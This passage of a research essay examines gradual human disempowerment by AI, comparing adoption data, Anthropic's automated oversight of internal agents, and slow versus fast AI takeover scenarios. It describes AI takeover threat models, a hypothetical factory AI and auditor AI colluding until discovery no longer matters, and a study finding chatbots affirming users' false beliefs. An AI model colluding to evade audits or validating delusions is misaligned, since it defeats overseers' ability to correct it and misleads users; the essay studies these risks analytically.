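Duvenaud answers that ownership protects people less than it seems to. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the wealth it created went to others. Ordinary investors in 2025 could not easily buy into the AI boom either, because several leading companies, including Anthropic and xAI, were private. Property also depends on courts and governments, and owners who contribute nothing might one day struggle to persuade those institutions to protect them. Duvenaud's mild existing example is property taxes, which can push elderly people out of houses larger than they need.

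Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would eventually stop collecting a small rent. The aristocracy's decline took generations, and none of his examples suggests that the owners of a modern company would lose their shares within five years. Slow courts and stable property law protect those owners, and faster AI does not remove that protection.

Most people own too little for this to help. Today, someone who loses everything can start again by working. Without paid work, Duvenaud said, a person who lost their savings might never recover, and those with no savings would depend on the state as soon as their wages disappeared. This part of the economic scenario would therefore unfold as quickly as automation does, even if wealthy people kept their influence for decades.

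### How quickly culture can change

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that compete to spread. Until now, the harm they could do has been limited, because a custom that destroys its community disappears with it. Duvenaud mentioned the Cathars, a now-vanished Christian sect that he described as rejecting both violence and sex. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, an idea could spread without keeping any people alive. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, called this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

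Some cultural changes take time because they depend on a new generation growing up. Children raised with AI tutors and companions, for example, may come to want different things from their parents. Other changes are dangerous because they are fast. Societies learned slowly and painfully to deal with spam, propaganda bots and addictive social media, and AI systems could test new ways to hold people's attention much faster than people learn to resist them. This is the same race between faults and repairs as in Christiano's stories.

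Two episodes suggest that such changes needn't take a generation. In early 2023, users discovered that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could turn into a volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. They posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, then about fifteen months old, but reversed the decision because so many users had become attached to it. Duvenaud pointed out that these users got what they wanted, so the episode was not a case of disempowerment. But it does show that users' attachment to an AI system can influence a large company's decisions within two years of the system's release.

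In an interview with Duvenaud, Rob Wiblin raised Davidson's objection that even if people stop making most films and books, producers will have to make what people like as long as people do most of the spending. Duvenaud agreed that there would be a market for human tastes, but expected it to be tiny beside the culture that machines make for each other. Davidson's point seems right for entertainment, which audiences pay for, so cultural disempowerment there would have to come after economic disempowerment. The point is less convincing for political persuasion, because its audience doesn't pay for it.

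People may also fail to notice what they are losing. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can tell when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering, but if AI changes what they want, it feels like an ordinary change of mind. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies that would set cultural standards for AI on 18-month cycles, which allows about thirteen cycles in twenty years and three in five years. Sahoo concedes that this is too slow to keep up with new products, and would therefore require companies to get permission before releasing a new kind of AI companion or storyteller.

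### Taxes, soldiers and the right to vote

Governments that rely on taxes from workers have a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and fairly content. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, have less reason to. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. When labour gets 60% of income, workers pay 69% of the taxes. When labour gets 10%, they pay 14%, yet revenue falls only from 26% to 21% of total income, and the economy may be much larger by then. This shift happens as fast as labour's share falls.

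The effect on politics is less certain. Duvenaud contrasted Saudi Arabia, where oil pays for comfortable jobs but people have little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy existed before the oil and could share out the money. Countries that are already democracies when AI takes over the work would start from something like Norway's position. Mowshowitz doubted that taxes matter much, noting that Americans who pay no income tax can still vote. He thought people's ability to refuse to work or to rebel mattered more.

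A rebellion's chances depend on who does the fighting. Today, someone who announces a coup on the radio still has to persuade the soldiers, and anyone who doubts the announcement can phone a soldier and ask. If a few administrators control an army of robots, they don't need soldiers' consent, and other people may not be able to find out who is in charge. Governments would need years to build such an army because new robot factories take so long to build. But they don't have to replace every soldier, since a much smaller force could be enough to control an unarmed population. They can also use software to watch existing cameras and predict protests, which requires hardly any construction.

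States could lose democracy faster than they developed it. Duvenaud cited an account in which eighteenth-century Prussia began educating its people because it needed large armies with muskets, although its elites disliked the idea. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in schools and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Duvenaud thinks the same process could run in reverse. If so, it need not take as long, because a state must teach a generation to read before it can benefit from their education, but it can stop listening to them at once. Germany's parliament gave up its powers less than two months after Hitler became chancellor in 1933.

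That regime still needed workers and soldiers, as every earlier dictatorship did. A government that could do without them would be new, though it might not abolish elections. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs and then find that they can't because of competition with other countries. But he noted that researchers disagree about how severe this pressure is. One group argues that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens, while in a rival model two great powers could keep each other in balance and still pay for generous welfare.

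Formal rights can thus outlast the bargaining power behind them. The British monarchy, for example, kept its ceremonies and many of its legal powers while Parliament came to make the decisions. Today, a month-long general strike could bring down almost any government. If AI ran the power stations, the farms and the police, the same strike might have little effect on the government, even if the constitution had not changed.

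The gap between rights and power would help people for a time, because legal rights take years to remove. Voters who were no longer needed could still use their votes to secure a guaranteed share of the new wealth. In a thirty-year transition, that opportunity could last through several parliaments. In a five-year transition, voters would probably still have the right to vote at the end, but might have used it only once.

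### If superintelligence comes first

If AI improves as fast as Lifland expects, whoever controls superintelligence might decide the future before most firms have finished replacing workers such as accountants. Duvenaud largely accepts this. He thinks the most likely outcome is that society moves some way towards gradual disempowerment, then loses control quickly because alignment fails or somebody seizes power. Mowshowitz calls the sudden dangers Phase 1 and gradual disempowerment Phase 2, and thinks humanity will be doing well if it survives to face Phase 2.

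The argument could still matter if superintelligence arrives. A partly disempowered society would be easier to take over, because a takeover would not need the support of human soldiers or officials. And if many companies and governments have obedient superintelligence, they would keep competing, but faster. Mowshowitz thinks each of them would have to put its AI in charge or lose to a rival that did.

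The objection is stronger if one government or company ends up in control. With no competitors to force people out, the ruler could be generous. But it would not need the population either, and nobody could make it stay generous. Duvenaud said he would be less afraid of a machine government that needed people than of a human government that didn't.

### Whether AI advisers could prevent it

Honest and loyal AI systems could warn people that they are losing influence and advise them on how to vote, what to buy and which laws to demand. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope. In 2025, he was working on one way to make such advice more trustworthy with several others, including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models. They wanted to train a model only on text written before 1930, ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, and use the results to improve forecasts of the future.

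Good advice alone does not produce agreement. Duvenaud gave the example of the First World War, which many people saw coming but could not prevent. His milder example was companies that become more bureaucratic every year while everyone complains. He thought things would go well if everyone received a wise adviser on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity, but he expected the powerful to get the best advisers first and use them to get ahead.

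Governments may also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal AI advisers. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, and a government could extend that restriction to hate speech and later to organising protests, until the public's advisers were far more restricted than those of officials. Duvenaud therefore favoured AI models that people can own and run themselves, although he also worried that such models could help terrorists make biological weapons.

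Mowshowitz saw some promise in asking an aligned superintelligence to solve the problem. He considered this much safer than asking AI to solve alignment, because by then people would already have a system they could trust. But they might have done something irreversible before they asked, such as releasing very powerful models to everybody.

Both replies depend on timing. Duvenaud described a window in which people still have influence but are bad at coordinating. AI will probably make coordination easier, for instance by enforcing treaties that neither side could otherwise trust, but people's influence will shrink at the same time. A longer transition would help only if coordination improved faster than influence declined. A short one gives advisers less time to help, though an adviser that spots a problem in its first month could save years of argument about whether it exists.

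### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude models rated the conversations, and in a test more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Two of the paper's four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

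Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, the chatbot told users they were right to think secret agents were following them. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

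The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted. These figures are probably too low, because many users who regret something never return to tell the chatbot. But for a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day.

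A second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, covered the year to the end of 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over that period, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. The models had changed, but perhaps the people who left ratings had also changed, or users had become more or less willing to confide in a chatbot. Users also rated risky conversations more favorably than average, which fits the claim that markets can reward AI for harming people.

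The study covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't follow what happens to a person over months. It also doesn't measure the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while having no power. An accountant might get excellent, honest advice from Claude every day until the firm no longer needs an accountant, and none of those conversations would count as disempowering. Conversely, thousands of people could send love letters they regret without changing who runs the economy.

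Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people who work alone. If members of those teams let the AI judge for them, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appeared to be doing it. Their study did not test this.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss across a whole society by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws have become for people to understand. Some of them have begun work on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud warned that many of the obvious statistics are ambiguous, since a person who makes every decision with an AI's help may be gaining control or losing it.

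## How fast firms have handed work to AI so far

Most surveys of AI in business ask only whether a firm or its staff use it at all. The US Census Bureau has been asking since 2023, which is long enough to compare the spread of AI with the failure stories. AI has spread quickly across the economy for a new technology, but few firms have let it replace much of what their employees do. Inside one leading AI company, people have handed a large part of the work to AI within months.

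### The argument for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and the product's use must then spread through the economy. Each happens at its own pace, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in how firms work.

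Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each stage. A model that passes the bar exam may be of little use to lawyers, because their job isn't to answer exam questions. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, its users have to learn how to work with it, and firms may have to reorganise. Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people have adopted it. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

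Narayanan uses radiology as an example of a forecast that went wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some identifiable ability that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

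Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. If they are right, firms could use AI everywhere without letting it run anything, and that would not produce a Production Web.

They have since changed their view of AI itself, but have hardly changed their view of how fast it will spread. In 2025 they rejected fast takeoff and considered superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended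 research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

Some of these delays could shrink. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs that must then wait years for clinical trials. They want to find out whether drugs could be tested faster, for instance through computer simulation. If such reforms succeed, AI will spread faster than history suggests.

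### What factory owners did with electric motors

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1919, and factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some forty years after the station opened.

The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This brought almost no measurable gain, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gain came when each machine got its own small motor. Without heavy shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with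 the machines arranged to suit the flow of materials. But owners had little reason to tear down old mills that still made money.

Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it had a noticeable effect only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Most firms that use AI today have not reorganized around it, much like the owners who kept their shafts. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports on extra questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it, and only 15% had built new workflows.

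For the failure stories, however, the relevant measure is how much work firms have handed over, not how much productivity has risen. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor depended on the power company from that day, whether or not it produced more. Likewise, a bank that lets AI approve its loans has handed over those decisions even if it saves no money. The forty-year delay therefore overstates how long the stories need. A better comparison is the spread of electric motors, which took about twenty years to go from less than 5% of factory power to half.

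### The argument for years

AI may spread faster than motors did because it is so easy to copy. Somebody had to build, ship and install every motor, whereas a company that has trained a model can offer it to all its customers on the same day. Running the model still takes computing power, which is one reason companies are spending more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. But one data centre can serve firms in every industry without any of them having to rebuild their premises.

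AI can also work through the email, spreadsheets and browsers that firms already have. The 64% who changed nothing are further evidence of this, since they could start using AI without reorganising. AI can also help to install itself, because connecting a new system to a firm's old records used to take programmers months, and programming is what AI agents do best. Anthropic's study of its coding tool Claude Code (2026) found that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

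*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to the historical comparison itself. It argues that they move from saying AI's effects arrive gradually to saying AI is continuous with past technologies, and then to calling it normal. The effects may well be gradual at first, but that doesn't tell us what comes later. This is a sound objection to treating history as proof, but it gives no reason to expect a transition in years. The essay also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

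The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that firms cannot let AI agents move money, change code and file paperwork until they have audit trails and clear standards of care. Courts, insurers and professional bodies have to help write those standards. One federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources.

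In programming, at least, firms have not always waited. Claude Code used to ask its user's permission before each action. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic announced that the tool would by default let a built-in classifier approve most actions for subscribers on several plans from 14 August 2026. Users can thus hand over thousands of small decisions through a software update, without a change in the law. Frey's objection is more persuasive for loans and court filings, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit.

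### What the surveys count

Headline figures on AI use differ widely because surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Gallup surveys American employees, and the consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has affected their operating profit.

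| Survey | Who or what counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses that used AI for any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
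| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

McKinsey's share is higher than the Census Bureau's, even though using AI is easier than getting an effect on profit from it, so the two must be surveying very different companies. Most American businesses are small, which pulls the Census figure down. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with five to nine employees, 21% did. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

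The Census series also has a break. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", which may confuse some respondents.

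With the broader question, the share has risen from 18% to 25% in about a year, so the ratio of users to non-users has grown by about half, from 0.22 to 0.33. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, half of American businesses will use AI by mid-2029 and 90% by late 2034. By comparison, the ratio of electric motor power to other power in factories grew by only about 16% a year between 1899 and 1919. Firms may also be underestimating how quickly they will adopt AI, since actual use is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

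But a business counts as an AI user even if one employee only asked a chatbot to rewrite an email, whereas a motor that drove a loom ran all day. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. An earlier estimate that Narayanan cites put generative AI at 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours in the United States, when about 40% of adults used it. Measured by hours, AI use was then roughly at the level electric motors had reached in 1899.

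McKinsey's figure for the share of companies that see any effect on profit from AI has also stopped rising. It is still 37%, even though more companies use AI than a year ago. This fits David's account of electrification, in which firms bought the new technology long before they knew how to profit from it.

### Jobs so far

AI has had little effect on total employment. In the Census Bureau's extra questions, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Executives in four countries gave a similar answer about the last three years, and expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

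Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count excludes job losses at firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave. Goldman's broader estimate, as Lichtenberg reports, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. At that rate, AI would need about 120 years to remove a tenth of US jobs. The rate could change, but it hasn't risen steadily so far. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, then for only 1,265 in October.

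Call centres are a better place to look for early effects, since chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and had since fallen 5.3%. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. At this pace, about 2% a year, employment would take about 35 years to halve.

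So one of the most exposed occupations is shrinking at roughly the pace of the thirty-year stories. But the current pace is weak evidence of how fast it could shrink, because in the previous section's wage model pay rises for most of the transition, and employment may hold up just as well until machines can do nearly everything a worker does.

### Inside an AI company

At the AI developer Anthropic, by contrast, engineers were producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). In its October securities filing, the company said Claude made more than 90% of its code contributions in September. The Decoder considered the real productivity gain unclear, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better software. The amount of code is itself a proxy that AI can easily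 increase.

Anthropic's other measure shows more about who decides what to do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) presents an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

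By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The ratio of Claude-led work to all other work thus grew about 35-fold in six months. In the whole economy, by comparison, the ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't grew by about half in a year.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. A slightly better model can move many types of task from collaborating to leading at once, even if nobody's working day changes much. Claude also rated its own company's use of Claude. Anthropic had almost none of the usual obstacles to adoption, since it makes the product, employs people who know how to use it and has no outside customer to persuade.

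Speed has increased less than automation has. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of a doubling in speed falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it considered most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

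How the work is supervised may matter more for the failure stories than how fast it was handed over. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened each decision in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. Other software reviewed the agents' work afterwards and picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those went to a human.

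People could not have done this checking themselves. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take about 17,000 people a month of full-time work. Anthropic has therefore automated most of its supervision along with the work, as people do in Christiano's stories once there are too many faults for them to find. This may work well, but the company has to judge that largely from its monitoring software's reports.

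### Use, delegation and dependence

Figures on AI use can mislead because a firm that uses AI may not have delegated decisions to it or come to depend on it. A hypothetical insurance company could go through all three stages. At first, its clerks use an AI system to summarise claims but decide each claim themselves. The company then delegates some decisions by letting the system approve any claim under $5,000, while a clerk checks a few each week. It depends on the system once it has ten times as many customers and too few clerks to handle their claims, because sick people would not get their money if it switched the system off.

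The failure stories require firms to delegate work to AI and come to depend on it. AI use can become universal without either happening, as spreadsheet use did. But widespread use makes later delegation quicker, because firms already have the software, the accounts and some experience with the system.

The evidence on delegation outside AI companies is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in late 2025, people gave Claude the whole task in about half of conversations on its consumer site and worked on the task with it in the other half. Anthropic's economic research found no steady trend, since handing over whole tasks became more common earlier in 2025 and then less common again. Businesses that built Claude into their own software delegated much more. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten of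 their interactions with it were automated. But "automated" here includes requests such as translating a letter into French, which delegate a task but leave the person who asked to decide what to do with the letter.

The Census Bureau's questions come closer to measuring delegation. Only 10% of the firms that used AI said it had taken over a task from an employee. Among the firms that said so, the share reporting that AI had taken over a moderate or large number of tasks rose from about 15% to 29% in two years. Since about a fifth of all firms used AI, those reporting a moderate or large number made up only about 0.6% of all firms. That share would reach half of all firms in about six and a half years if it doubled every year, or about thirteen if it doubled every two years. The survey ended in February 2026, before many of the year's more capable agents appeared, so the share may already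 be higher.

None of these surveys measures dependence. A survey could do so by asking how long a firm could keep serving its customers if its AI systems stopped working tomorrow, and how long it would need to hire and train replacements. Anthropic probably could not keep serving its customers for long, but they would lose a useful tool rather than a necessity such as food. Even the most automated company in these figures has not yet made society dependent on its AI, if dependence is judged by how much harm a shutdown would do.

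A firm can come to depend on AI before people forget their skills. The insurance company's former clerks may remember how to assess a claim, but there are too few of them for the new volume of work. A firm that grows quickly with AI can become dependent within a few years of delegating the work, whereas one that stays the same size could rehire the people it dismissed.

### A few sectors or the whole economy

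Some of the stories require AI to spread widely. People would lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe only if most of them lost their wages. Automating the software industry would not cause that, because the American information sector, which includes publishing and much of the software business, employs about 2% of workers. Critch's Production Web also requires mines, factories and utilities, although a much smaller set of firms would be enough to make people depend on it.

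Other failures could begin in a single sector, and they would barely show up in a national survey. If a sector makes up 2% of businesses and AI use there goes from 60% to 100%, the national figure rises by 0.8 percentage points, which it now gains in about six weeks. The rise would be the same even if AI had also taken over every decision in the sector.

AI development is the most important sector because firms in every other sector adopt its products along with any hidden faults, as in the laboratory version of Christiano's story. Speed also matters more in this sector because the laboratories are the main rivals in the race that discourages people from slowing down.

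Finance can influence other industries without automating them. An automated fund that decides which farms get loans can affect what they grow, even if people still drive the tractors. Trading firms have also long delegated decisions to ordinary software. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue, but people stopped the program and the stock market kept operating. Knight had let software make decisions too fast for anyone to check, but the rest of the economy didn't depend on the firm.

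In defence, the need for speed can justify handing decisions to machines even when nobody wants to. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at an incoming missile by itself because a crew might react too late. Its task is narrow and the crew can switch it off. With Christiano's drone armies, commanders no longer understand the battle as a whole, and a country that switched its drones off would lose. Those conditions depend on rival armies' weapons, so they could arise while most offices and shops still used AI only for email.

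A shared supplier can also spread dependence far beyond the firms that chose it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. If a few banks, power companies and freight firms came to rely on the same AI model, their customers would rely on it too. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI themselves in the last two weeks, so its figures would not include this indirect dependence.

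## Which parts of the stories survive a shorter timetable

If most firms keep handing over decisions to AI as slowly as they do now, people will have decades to notice a structural failure and correct it. If other firms delegate as quickly as Anthropic has, people may have only a few years. Either story needs an explanation of why nobody stops the failure, and that explanation depends on how long the failure takes to unfold.

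In 2021 Clarke, who had already criticised Part I of Christiano's essay, worked with Sammy Martin to compare seven stories, including Christiano's and Critch's. Martin introduced the two resulting essays in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* They counted a story as an AI takeover if AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most important decisions about the future, even if people give those decisions away and nobody uses force.

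### Pressure in place of sudden capability

In the older story of a single superintelligent machine, developers need to make only one or two bad decisions, such as building the system and then releasing it, because it then improves too fast for anyone to stop it. In a slow story, misaligned systems operate for years, and people have many chances to reconsider. Clarke and Martin concluded that a slow story therefore depends on strong competitive pressure, which gives people an incentive to keep deploying AI despite the danger.

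The more alarming AI systems look, the stronger the pressure to keep deploying them has to be. Christiano's Part I has few visible disasters, so the pressure needn't be exceptional. In the Production Web, people can see for years that they are losing control and still continue, which takes very strong pressure. In Part II, firms keep deploying AI systems even after the systems have done serious damage.

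These ratings are rough. Clarke and Martin wrote in one essay that Christiano's 2021 story needs more pressure than Part I, because people see more accidents, and in the other that it needs less, because people cooperate more on repairs.

AI systems in the slow stories don't need to be as capable. A system that starts with nothing has to be able to defeat everyone, whereas one that already runs factories and drones only has to keep control of them. Experts at the time also gave the best-known slow stories, taken together, more weight than the story of a single superintelligence. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the researchers gave a 16% chance that the cause was a single superintelligence, 16% that it was something like Part II, and 18% that it was something like Part I.

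History has examples of both weak and strong pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars where the weapons might have brought a temporary advantage, but countries kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. Clarke and Martin thought AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if people had already seen a small version of the disaster, harm followed quickly after a bad decision, and everyone knew in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. A short timetable makes harm follow sooner, but it also leaves less time for people to learn from a small disaster. In a twenty-year story, firms could profit for a decade before the damage was obvious, as oil companies did.

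Some of the pressure exists from the first day, however long the story lasts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers who hire people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few such rules or costs apply to AI. But competition doesn't always make companies careless. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch cites policy research that found both races to the top and races to the bottom, and he expects competition to work differently in different industries.

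### Faults that people can patch for a while

Patchability is how far people can correct AI misbehaviour with case-by-case fixes, such as adding sensors or changing what they reward. Clarke and Martin, who call it "hackability", argued that the danger is greatest when patchability is intermediate. If patches always work, people can correct AI systems all the way to safe superintelligence. If patches never work, early systems will keep causing accidents, and people will probably slow down. At intermediate patchability, patches work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. Each successful fix makes people more confident, so they hand over more decisions, until they depend on systems they can no longer correct.

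Competent people can make things worse by repairing every early fault, because this postpones the failure until the systems are more powerful. Clumsier repairs would lead to a series of disasters that might frighten governments into a moratorium. Capable systems may also give no warning. For example, an AI that runs a factory and one that audits it might both realize that someone would eventually discover their collusion, and wait to collude until discovery no longer mattered.

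Whether the middle case is dangerous depends on the order of two events. Let *t*<sub>D</sub> be the time at which society comes to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, and *t*<sub>P</sub> the time at which patches stop working. The dangerous case is

*t*<sub>D</sub> < *t*<sub>P</sub> < ∞

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society becomes dependent after ten years and patches stop working after fifteen. If everything happens five times as fast, dependence comes after two years and the patches fail after three, so the order is the same. But if only AI development is five times as fast, and firms take five years to become dependent, the patches fail after three years, while people can still switch the systems off. In this case uneven compression helps because the warning comes in time, which it would not have done in the slow version.

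That benefit depends on the patches failing visibly, and a system that can defeat every patch after three years may also be able to seize control that nobody has given it. Small disasters can also weaken the people who are supposed to learn from them. Clarke and Martin imagined a series in which an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities, and each disaster leaves people less able to handle the next. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal essay by an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how its author went from expecting something like Christiano's 2019 story to considering a more chaotic catastrophe the most likely kind.

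In the fastest stories, how easily a system could be fixed hardly matters, because nobody has time to fix it. Clarke and Martin thought the DAOs in Critch's flash economy might be fairly easy to correct, but that people have no opportunity to agree to correct them. Extra time would help more in the flash economy than in a story where people have already tried every repair they can think of.

### Whether more time helps

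In a comment on Critch's post, Martin wrote that a slow Production Web requires people to fail to cooperate for much longer than a fast one does. Martin knew of no exact precedent for such a long failure, though the approach to the Second World War and the response to Covid came close. Martin therefore considered the fast version more certain to happen once its technical conditions were met. Martin also thought that a slow enough takeoff would make the danger from a single rebellious machine minimal, leaving failures involving many AI systems as the main remaining risk.

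The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that people have a one-in-ten chance each year of agreeing to stop a dangerous process, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that they fail every time is

0.9² = 81% over two years

0.9⁵ ≈ 59% over five years

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% over twenty years

This assumes that people are as able to act in year twenty as in year one. If automated companies gain influence over governments, their yearly chance of success should fall. If it halves every five years, the chance of failing in all twenty years is 47%, and unlimited time only lowers that to 45%. Nearly all the benefit of a slow timetable then comes from the early years, when people can still act but have the least evidence that they need to.

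Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same problem as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap may still be safe if control had a large margin to begin with, and that an unchanged gap may already be dangerous. So we can conclude little from the length of the timetable without some idea of what people would do with the time.

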